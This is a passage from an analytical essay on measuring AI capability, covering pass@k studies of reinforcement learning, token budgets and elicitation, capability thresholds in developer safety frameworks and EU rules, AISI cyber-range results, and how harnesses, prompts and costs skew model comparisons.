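*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a model for longer and on more subjects. According to Wen and colleagues, it found new reasoning patterns after training but also some loss in pass@k, and suggested that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and too few steps. The falling pass@256 scores on Omni-MATH come from 450 training steps on mathematics alone, so they can't rule out that longer training on more subjects would give a different result.

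Cai and colleagues tried to help models learn from problems on which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they drew 256 samples per problem to find the ones at or just beyond the model's limit. They gave the model a teacher model's worked solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on all three tests, by up to 24 points, and lowered Llama-3.1-8B's on all three, by up to 18.

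The paper reports that 226 of the 538 problems the original models had failed became solvable. As Cai and colleagues themselves calculate, though, a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2% per attempt. At a rate of 0.5%, the original model would have a 72% chance of solving the problem in another 256 attempts without any training. The counts are also uncertain, because the reported pass@256 scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply 53 unsolved problems, while the paper counts 86.

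Some of the improvement could also come from adapting to the test conditions rather than from learning mathematics. One of the original models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used as a judge, is a reasoning model, yet it scored only 15.2% on MATH500 in one attempt. The older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.8%. The test conditions probably didn't suit the reasoning model, perhaps because they cut off its long reasoning.

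Even if we accept the gain, it doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone extends what a model can solve, because the method also uses a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model can have that effect. A comparison with models that got only the teacher's solutions would help separate the effects of the teacher and reinforcement learning.

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) change how responses are sampled from a base model, without training it further. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and tends to keep versions to which the model gives a higher overall probability. This favors responses the model already finds likely. If one response is twice as probable as another, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 16 times as probable. Karan and Du report that, on several tests, single answers produced this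 way are about as accurate as those of models trained with reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that such training mostly sharpens what the base model already contains. The method also selects a response without an answer key. However, it generates many more tokens for each answer, so the gain requires added computation.

Yue and colleagues seem right that, in the typical case they studied, most of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning comes from solving more reliably the problems the base model could already solve occasionally. The evidence for a fixed limit is much weaker, because results at k = 256 vary by model and algorithm, and a teacher's solutions can apparently move the limit.

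### How much of the answer comes from the search

The same reasoning applies when a new prompt, rather than training, raises a score. To interpret a success under the old prompt, we need to know how much of the answer could have come from the search alone.

Picking one of k samples provides at most log₂ k bits of information, which is 8 bits for 256 samples and about 13 bits for 10,000. The table compares this limit with the information in different kinds of answer.

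| Answer | Bits | Blind attempts per success, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 2 | 4 |
| The final order of five cups | about 7 | 120 |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | about 10 | 1,000 |
| One particular program of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000 | about 1,560 | about 10⁴⁷⁰ |

If the search supplies as many bits as the answer contains, a success shows nothing about the model, because a checker with the answer key could have found the answer among random guesses. If the answer contains far more bits than the search supplies, the model must have supplied the rest. Many different programs can solve the same problem, which reduces the number of bits needed to specify a solution, but the number is still more than the 13 bits the search could supply. Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct number also raises the number of bits needed, because the model must then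 produce a text that would hardly ever arise by chance, rather than just a 10-bit answer.

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's success rate on a programming problem from 1% to 60% per attempt. Under the old prompt, 256 attempts would have had a 92% chance of producing at least one working program, so the ability was latent and the new prompt made it more reliable. Now suppose instead that 10,000 attempts under the old prompt all fail. The old success rate is then probably below 0.03%, and the new prompt lets the model solve a problem it couldn't solve even with many attempts. The new prompt may have supplied information or led the model to write out steps it had been skipping.

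A fair comparison needs the same token limit for attempts under both prompts. When a prompt requires a single-token answer, taking more samples doesn't give the model more computation on the question, because each sample is drawn from the same probabilities. On the problem about a juggler with 16 balls, text-davinci-002 answered 8 instead of 4. Enough samples would eventually include 4, because it is a small number, but that wouldn't show that the model had worked out the answer. A better test is to change 16 to 24 and see whether 6 becomes more likely and 4 less likely.

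When the model is free to write before answering, a successful sample may include reasoning steps, as it usually did when Wang and Zhou tried ten different first words. Such a sample doesn't show that the model could have answered without writing those steps.

Success at large k is therefore evidence of a latent capability when chance can't explain it, but the capability is only to succeed at about the model's per-attempt rate. Whether the model can do the task in practice also depends on how an answer is selected from the attempts. A model with a 1% success rate will usually succeed within 256 attempts if a reliable checker picks the answer, but without a checker it will be wrong 99% of the time.

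### Many short attempts or one long one

An evaluator with a fixed token budget can use it in parallel, on many separate attempts, or serially, on one long chain of thought. With 13,056 tokens, for example, a model with GPT-J's 28 layers could make 256 attempts, each with 50 tokens of working and a one-token answer, or one attempt with 13,055 tokens of working and a one-token answer. An intermediate result can pass through at most 1,428 layers before the answer in a short attempt, and at most 365,568 in the long one.

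Equal numbers of tokens don't take quite the same amount of computation, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. The long chain would take about a quarter more computation in a model of GPT-J's size, according to the formula Brown and colleagues use. An evaluator who wants to match computation would have to shorten the chain somewhat.

Serial depth matters in the cups problem because each new order depends on the previous one. Suppose a list has 20 swaps, the model writes each new order correctly 99% of the time, and it can write 20 orders in total. One chain of 20 gets the final order right 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. Four attempts of five orders each also total 20, but each attempt stops with 15 swaps left. If the model then has to guess among the 120 possible orders, at least one of the four guesses is right only 3.3% of the time. The attempts can't build on each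 other, so extra samples, like dots, add parallel work but no serial depth.

Parallel attempts do better than one long chain when a problem needs a good idea more than a long calculation. Suppose a short attempt is enough to solve the problem, but the model starts with a workable approach only half the time and never switches from a bad one. A single chain then succeeds half the time however long it gets, while four independent attempts have a 94% chance of including a correct solution. A model that can detect its mistakes can get a similar benefit within one long chain by trying a second approach after the first fails. It can also use information from the failed attempt, and it doesn't need an outside checker if it can check its own work well enough.

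Brown and colleagues made a related comparison at fixed total computation, between a small Llama model with more samples and a large one with fewer. The small model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and a set of formal proofs, while the large one almost always did better on competitive programming. This comparison varied model size rather than chain length, but here too, more attempts made up for weaker ones only on some tasks. To find out whether a model can do a task at all, it makes sense to give each attempt enough tokens to finish and use the remaining computation for more attempts.

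## What the answer means for capability thresholds

The choice of prompt and token budget matters most when a company uses a test result to decide how to handle a model. Several AI developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for further safeguards, and they rely on tests to judge whether a model has reached one. A score below the threshold may be wrong because the evaluator missed a latent capability. It may also be accurate for the number of tokens the evaluator allowed but understate what the model can do for a user who allows more. The first problem calls for better elicitation, while the second requires deciding which token budget to judge the model by.

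### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models at the High level, and during development as well for models at the Critical level. In cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with hardly any human guidance.

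Evaluators can't try a model on every well-protected target, so they infer what it can do from a limited set of tasks. Success on a realistic task is direct evidence that the model can do it. If the model fails, evaluators can conclude that it is below the threshold only if they also assume that nobody else will get more out of it than they did. A better prompt or a larger budget can make that assumption false.

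Evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold is often inconclusive. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased, and paused work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Later that month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. Anthropic's biology tests could neither exclude a high risk nor demonstrate one, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). If a developer adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a threshold, it needs evidence that the model lacks the capability before it can forgo them, but weak elicitation and small budgets both make a model look less able than it is.

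### Correcting a score or choosing a budget

Suppose a threshold is 50% on some set of tasks, and a model scores 20% with a million tokens per task. If a reworded prompt raises the score to 60% with the same number of tokens and no added information, the 20% understated what the model could do. The evaluator should use the 60% instead, and should also try the new prompt on older models that stayed below the threshold with the old prompt, since people are already using them.

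Better elicitation means trying more prompts, worked examples and tools, and fine-tuning the model where possible. In one of Hofstätter and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning recovered a planted ability that prompting had missed. No search covers every method, so a developer can allow for what the search missed by adding a safety margin, for example by applying the safeguards at 40% instead of 50%.

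If reaching 60% takes ten million tokens, however, the 20% score was accurate for the budget tested. The evaluator has to decide which token budget the threshold refers to and test the model at that budget. A margin based on past discoveries of better prompts won't help much, because the size of the gain now depends on how many more tokens a user devotes to the task. A margin wide enough for ten times the tokens may be too narrow for a thousand times. A test at one budget also sets no upper bound on scores at larger ones, so a model that fails at ten million tokens may still succeed at a hundred million.

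A gain from prompting can come partly from revealing latent capability and partly from adding computation, so finding the best method at a small budget and then scaling it up isn't enough. For example, the best sampling temperature for a Codex model was higher for a hundred attempts than for one. An evaluator who chose the temperature using single attempts would have underestimated what the model could do with a hundred.

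### Gains measured in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common scale for such gains. They ask how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the new method. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

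1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance p without the method.
2. Measure the performance p* of the same model with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide to get the gain, C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers train each model as efficiently as possible for its compute.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, chain of thought improved the GSM8K performance of the 62-billion-weight version of PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion-weight version did. Google trained both on 780 billion tokens. Training compute is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, which gives about 2.9 × 10²³ operations for the smaller model and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the larger one, a ratio of 8.7 that Davidson and colleagues round to 9. The true gain is probably somewhat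 higher, because the smaller model with chain of thought did better than the larger one without it.

The calculation uses only scores and training compute, so it gives a number whether the method uncovered an ability or added computation. When applying a threshold, the developer should judge the model as if it were larger by roughly that amount. The number doesn't include how much computation the method adds each time someone uses it, which Davidson and colleagues estimate separately.

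| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many tests | About 10 times |
| Writing 100 solutions and letting a second trained model pick one | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 200 times |

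Toolformer and the 100 solutions are close on this scale, but each answer costs the user about 200 times as much with the 100 solutions. A developer that sees only the gains can't tell which ones a user with little money could get.

The scale has other limits. A gain on one task may not carry over to another. Toolformer got no better at translation even though it had a translation tool. C′ also has no meaningful value for a task that no plain model of realistic size can do. Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other people's papers and ran no experiments. Their values describe models from 2023 and earlier, so they aren't estimates for current models. The team already found smaller gains from chain of thought on the newer models that Lanham and colleagues had tested.

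Davidson and colleagues recommend a "safety buffer", which means starting safeguards below the level of capability considered dangerous. Their results suggest that the buffer has to allow for several methods being used together. Fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text improved its results on mathematics tests as much as increasing training compute more than 67-fold would. Adding a vote among many answers raised that figure to more than 2,000-fold on two of the tests.

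### Cyber tests at larger budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how performance on cybersecurity tasks changes with the token budget. Some of its tasks are narrow puzzles in which the model must obtain a hidden piece of text. Others are cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

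AISI found that models solved about 8% of the narrow tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million. A hundred runs of a million tokens each would use as many tokens as one run of 100 million, but would probably produce no completions, since each run has to start again from the first step.

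*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by about the same amount. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, so the budget is a bigger obstacle than expertise.

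AISI also reports an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest models on its narrow tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, removing the token cap would have raised success rates so much that AISI could not calculate horizons reliably.

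Gains in other subjects are less even. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five public tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as solved if any answer was correct. When a model's text grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary so the model could keep working. The table gives the average gain in percentage points, except for HealthBench, where it uses the test's own points.

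| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

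The small gains on the two programming tests came from modest increases to already large budgets. On HealthBench, by contrast, using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure counts right answers that the model later replaced. A person who can't recognise a correct answer would therefore get less from the extra tokens than these scores suggest. In the cyber tests, models did receive feedback when they succeeded. Such feedback is realistic where an attacker can see whether an attack worked, but less so for advice that someone has to try out in a laboratory.

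McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether the gains had levelled off. To estimate the growth per tenfold increase in tokens, they subtracted the score at half the maximum budget from the score at the full budget and divided by log₁₀ 2. They counted growth below one point as a plateau. If a score rises by 3 points between 25 million and 50 million tokens, for example, the growth is about 10 points per tenfold increase, so the test stopped too early to show the model's limit.

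By this measure, all ten models on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. The other two had stopped improving at very different levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, seems to have reached its limit, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. After testing an earlier version of Mythos Preview, AISI had expected it to keep improving beyond 100 million. A plateau is the best available evidence that more tokens won't help, but only for the tools and methods tested. Better software for managing long runs could lead to further improvement.

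### Three completions in ten attempts

Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack on a cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts, each with 100 million tokens. An attack of that length won't succeed by luck, so even one completion shows that the model has the necessary skills. If the threshold is the ability to carry out such an attack at this budget, the model meets it.

Ten attempts provide much less evidence about reliability. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, so the result doesn't show whether the model would meet a threshold that required success half the time.

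Reliability matters less to anyone who can try again. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. The first success takes 3.3 attempts on average, or at most about 333 million tokens. But if a failed attempt alerts the defenders, the attacker may get only one attempt, and the relevant chance of success is 30%. A capability threshold is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the number of attempts and the number of tokens.

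Failures are harder to interpret. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After five failures in five attempts, it could be as high as 45%, and AISI gave several models an average of five runs at 100 million tokens. These upper bounds apply only to the token budget tested.

### What current rules require

In Europe, the main document on testing is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to follow to meet the AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives the enforcement date as 2 August 2026, a year after the obligations began. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that a risk assessment should account for the computing resources the developer can reasonably foresee being available when people use the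 model.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code's appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, minimise under-elicitation, and match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use. The examples include prompt engineering and fine-tuning, which can uncover latent abilities, and adapting test-time compute, which changes the compute budget. Developers already report some of this, such as flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in tests concerning chemical and biological weapons. The Code doesn't set a token limit, so developers have to work out how many tokens a realistic misuser could afford.

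The AI Act itself uses a simpler measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the Code's safety chapter questioned whether that number would stay suitable, since they had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies. The measure also doesn't account for anything that happens after training. If a method has a compute-equivalent gain of 9, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would perform on the task in question like one trained with 1.8 × 10²⁵, but the presumption still wouldn't apply to it.

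OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document about the company's legal duties, explains that its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on such legal limits. The April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* describes continuing work on elicitation techniques and treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on capability, a line quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. That reading is right whether prompting reveals latent capability or adds computation, but it leaves open how far above the bound the safeguards should reach. The framework combines tests that OpenAI can easily run often with rarer, more thorough ones. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

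According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's earlier testing rules included numerical requirements, such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. If that buffer referred to training compute, chain of thought alone would have exceeded it on GSM8K, with a gain of about ninefold. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these rules with general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would affect performance. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large a buffer should be.

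The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to investigate the case for risk, and it publishes its reasoning in regular reports. The consequences of a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has no longer promised to pause automatically.

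Some of Anthropic's thresholds nevertheless imply a budget. One way to cross the threshold for automated research is for models to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. A model that could do the work only at fifty times the cost wouldn't qualify this way. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars. At an assumed $2 per million tokens, $1 million buys 500 billion tokens, 5,000 times as many as a run of 100 million. Judging whether a model crosses this threshold requires much more extrapolation from the test than judging a threshold about individuals with basic training.

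### If the user gets the output either way

One can accept all the evidence about prompts and tokens and still think that the distinction between latent capability and added computation has no bearing on risk. If a model helps someone break into a hospital's network, the harm to patients is the same whether this took 50 million tokens or one cleverly worded sentence. On this view, the developer should test the model with the best methods and the largest budget that a misuser could plausibly have, base its decision on the result, and leave the source of the gain to researchers.

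This argument is correct for a single decision about a model and a known group of users. A test at the users' budget, with methods as good as theirs, already includes both kinds of gain. But developers seldom know that budget, and they often have to make decisions that stay in force after the test is out of date, so it helps to know what someone misusing the model must do to get the extra performance.

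Once someone publishes a prompt that brings out a latent ability at no extra length, every user can copy it for free, whereas users must pay for added computation each time. McFadyen and colleagues therefore treat the lower end of a performance curve as evidence about misuse by people with few resources, and the upper end as evidence about well-funded groups. But cost may not limit cyberattacks for long. At $2 per million tokens, a run of 100 million tokens costs $200. Even a task that needs $200,000 of tokens today would cost $12,500 in four years if the price halved every year.

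The difference also affects what a developer can do after release. A company that runs the model on its own servers can limit tokens, charge for them or investigate unusually long runs. It can't stop people from sharing a prompt, but it can train the model to refuse the request. Limiting the length of a conversation offers little protection because a user can carry a summary into a new one, much as the software did for McFadyen and colleagues' models. If anyone can download the weights, the company can't control which prompts people use or how many tokens the model generates.

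The strongest reason to keep the two apart is forecasting. Nobody can predict when someone will find a better prompt, but gains from larger budgets often follow a curve that an evaluator can measure and extrapolate, at least a short way. AISI had estimated that time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. At that rate, the time horizon at that budget would take about 13 months to grow from 2 hours to 14. Someone who pays for 50 million tokens can get roughly a 14-hour horizon now. A developer that planned its safeguards from the capped scores would therefore overestimate the time it had to prepare by about a year.

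The capped scores can also understate how fast capabilities are improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A 60% steeper slope would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five months. AISI considers it an open question how well runs with small token budgets can predict runs with large ones, so a developer that extrapolates such a curve needs a margin for forecast error as well as one for undiscovered prompts.

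## Comparing models tested with different methods

Developers use scores to claim that one model is better than another, but the prompt and token budget can decide which model scores higher. For example, Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) compares Gemini Ultra, then the company's largest model, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on the MMLU exam questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
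|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 32 sampled chains of thought | 90.04 | 87.29 |

GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 2.7 points with five examples, but Gemini Ultra led by 2.75 points with 32 reasoning chains. In the second method, the program accepts an answer only if enough chains agree on it, using a threshold the team chose on separate validation questions. Otherwise, it uses the model's greedy answer without written reasoning. Switching from five examples to this method cut Gemini Ultra's errors by 39% but GPT-4's by only 7%.

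Google presented Gemini Ultra as the first model to reach human-expert level on MMLU, which the test's creators put at 89.8%. It reached that level only with the 32 chains. Google also compared Gemini's 90.04% with a previous best of 86.4%, which GPT-4 scored with five examples. When both models use the chains, Gemini's lead shrinks from 3.6 points to 2.75.

On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, Gemini Ultra scored 59.4% in one attempt and 62.4% with a vote among 32 samples. The version of GPT-4 that reads images scored 56.8% in one attempt. Gemini Ultra was ahead with either method, but its team claimed a lead of more than five points, over half of which came from the vote.

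These models are long out of date, but the MMLU comparison is still useful because it reports scores for both models under both methods, and their order reverses when the method changes.

### One model, two harnesses

Current models raise the same problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. An evaluator runs it through a harness, software that shows the model the state of the game, passes the model's moves back to the game and determines what the model can read from earlier turns. The score reflects both the share of games completed and how many moves the model needs compared with people.

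ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI designed for its models. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, compaction, shortens a long conversation so the model can continue from its earlier work. The table gives the score in per cent and the total cost, to the nearest hundred dollars, for five of the six reasoning settings.

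| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Provider Adapter scored higher at a lower cost in every row. On games that both harnesses solved at the same reasoning setting, it also used 49% fewer tokens in total, so added computation can't explain the gain. A model that loses its reasoning after each move has to work out the game again. The Standard score therefore understates what Astra can do when the software preserves its work.

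ARC Prize reports scores from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, where deciding what to write down is part of the task. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter are so close to 100% that a better model could barely score higher.

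TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that much of the launch coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, while Astra's came from a different one. Of the 92-point difference, 55 points come from replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness and 37 from then changing Astra's harness.

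Changing the harness first could give a different split, because Sol gains from the same features. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had dropped Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI was testing its own model, but the result agrees with what ARC Prize later found for Astra. Astra's 99.9% comes from a different, semi-private set of games, so comparing it with Sol's 38.3% doesn't show how far apart the models are when both have these features.

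The software vendor Strands Agents makes an even larger claim in *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*: Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the vendor's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. This needs independent confirmation. If it holds for the same games, a near-perfect score doesn't distinguish Astra from Opus 5, which has half Astra's Standard score.

### Two solved problems or five

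Differences in spending and number of attempts can also make models hard to compare. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 mathematical conjectures, mostly posed by Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

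Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solved problem. Epoch AI stresses that five out of 68 isn't a benchmark score. Comparing it with Claude Fable 5.1's zero would mean comparing many attempts with one.

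The extra attempts help interpret the two official successes. A result of two to none alone is weak evidence, because if two equally good models differed on two problems, there would be a 50% chance that the same model solved both. But Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, so luck is unlikely to explain its successes there. The other models had only one attempt at each problem, so it is unclear how often they would succeed with more.

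The costs of these ten solutions also show how much the $300 limit matters. With a limit of $100 per attempt, only two of the six attempts at problem 74 would have finished, and none of the four at problem 126. With $200, four attempts at problem 74 and two at problem 126 would have finished. These counts are approximate because a model that is told its limit may spend at a different rate.

A model may be the first to solve a problem only because someone tried it before the others. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the first solution to another open problem, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then used its own software to test other models on the problem, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 all solved it at least some of the time.

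### When the same test is harder for one model

Giving every model the same prompt and settings can still be unfair, as Hu and Frank (2024) show in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They borrow the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where it means the difficulties a test adds beyond the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, babies of six to nine months can look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

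Hu and Frank asked whether such demands harm weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights and measured each of four abilities in two ways.

| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
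| Predicting a passage's last word | Respond to a question about what comes next | Read off the word's probability |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the probabilities of the sentences |

The gap between the two tests tended to shrink as models got larger. The trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting a tempting answer, but in the Pythia family the gaps mostly stayed flat. Training had a similar effect. Hu and Frank measured pattern completion and word prediction at ten points during the training of one model, OLMo 7B, and the less demanding tests detected both abilities earlier.

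Two models that know grammar equally well can therefore get different scores when an evaluator asks them the same question about it, because the score partly measures how well each model handles the question. The experiments used base models and mostly one wording per question, so the gap may be larger or smaller in current assistants. Hu and Frank also didn't test chain-of-thought prompting.

Whether a demand is unfair depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. ARC Prize treats choosing what to write down as part of playing an unfamiliar game, while OpenAI attributes much of Sol's confusion to the harness. Evaluators should remove the need to choose what to write down if they are testing whether a model can learn a game, but keep it if they are testing whether the model can manage its own memory.

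### The best conditions for each model

Harding and Sharadin also reject the idea that models' abilities must be compared under identical conditions. Developers use different architectures and training to give models different abilities, so the models probably also face different obstacles to showing those abilities. In their vase example, a second expert, Elyna, might be able to spot forgeries only while humming show tunes. Testing both experts in a silent room would then hide her ability but not the other expert's.

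They propose finding the conditions under which each model does best and comparing the models there, even if each needs a different prompt. They require that the model be trying to do the task, which excludes prompts that contain the answer, and they recommend separate tests for memorised answers.

HELM, a large 2022 comparison of models, used the same prompting strategies for all of them, partly because its creators regarded prompts as the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that claims about what people can do with a model are separate from claims about what the model can do. Both kinds of claim matter in practice. A company whose staff will all use one standard prompt needs to know which model works best with it, even if the prompt fails to bring out another model's greater ability.

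One practical difficulty with the proposal is that nobody knows a model's best conditions. Testers can use only the best found so far, and developers usually search harder with their own models. Suppose two models both answer 70% of questions correctly on average, whatever the prompt. On a 200-question test, luck alone typically moves a score by about three points. If a team tries 20 prompts on its own model and reports the best result, it can expect a score of about 76%, assuming the luck is independent from prompt to prompt. The other model, tested with one prompt, would score 70% on average. Choosing the prompt on a separate set of questions removes this advantage, as long as results from the final test don't influence the choice.

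The other difficulty is that if the best conditions allow any number of tokens, a model may win only because its evaluator used more. Harding and Sharadin base the choice of prompt on the setting where people will use the model, so an evaluator can add a limit on tokens or money that fits that setting. Comparing models then requires a rule for making the limits equal.

### Equal tokens or equal cost

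Equal token limits aren't a neutral basis for comparison, because a token isn't a standard unit. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic split the same prompt into tokens differently. Token prices also vary. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 read exactly the same number of tokens and wrote about two million each, but Opus cost $56.62 and Haiku $11.02.

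*APEX-Accounting* (2026) sets the same spending limit per task for every model, using caps of $1, $5, $10 and $50. It converts dollars into tokens by assuming that 90% of tokens are input and 10% are output. Raising the cap improved scores by very different amounts. The gain was greatest for models such as Claude Fable 5, whose tokens are so expensive that a low cap allows very few. At the higher caps, models on average spent less than the limit, so a cap doesn't show what an evaluator actually spent.

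Comparing models at equal cost is useful to buyers, but it is a poor measure of ability because developers set the prices. If a developer halves a model's price, the model can use twice as many tokens within the same budget and may overtake a rival, even though its weights haven't changed.

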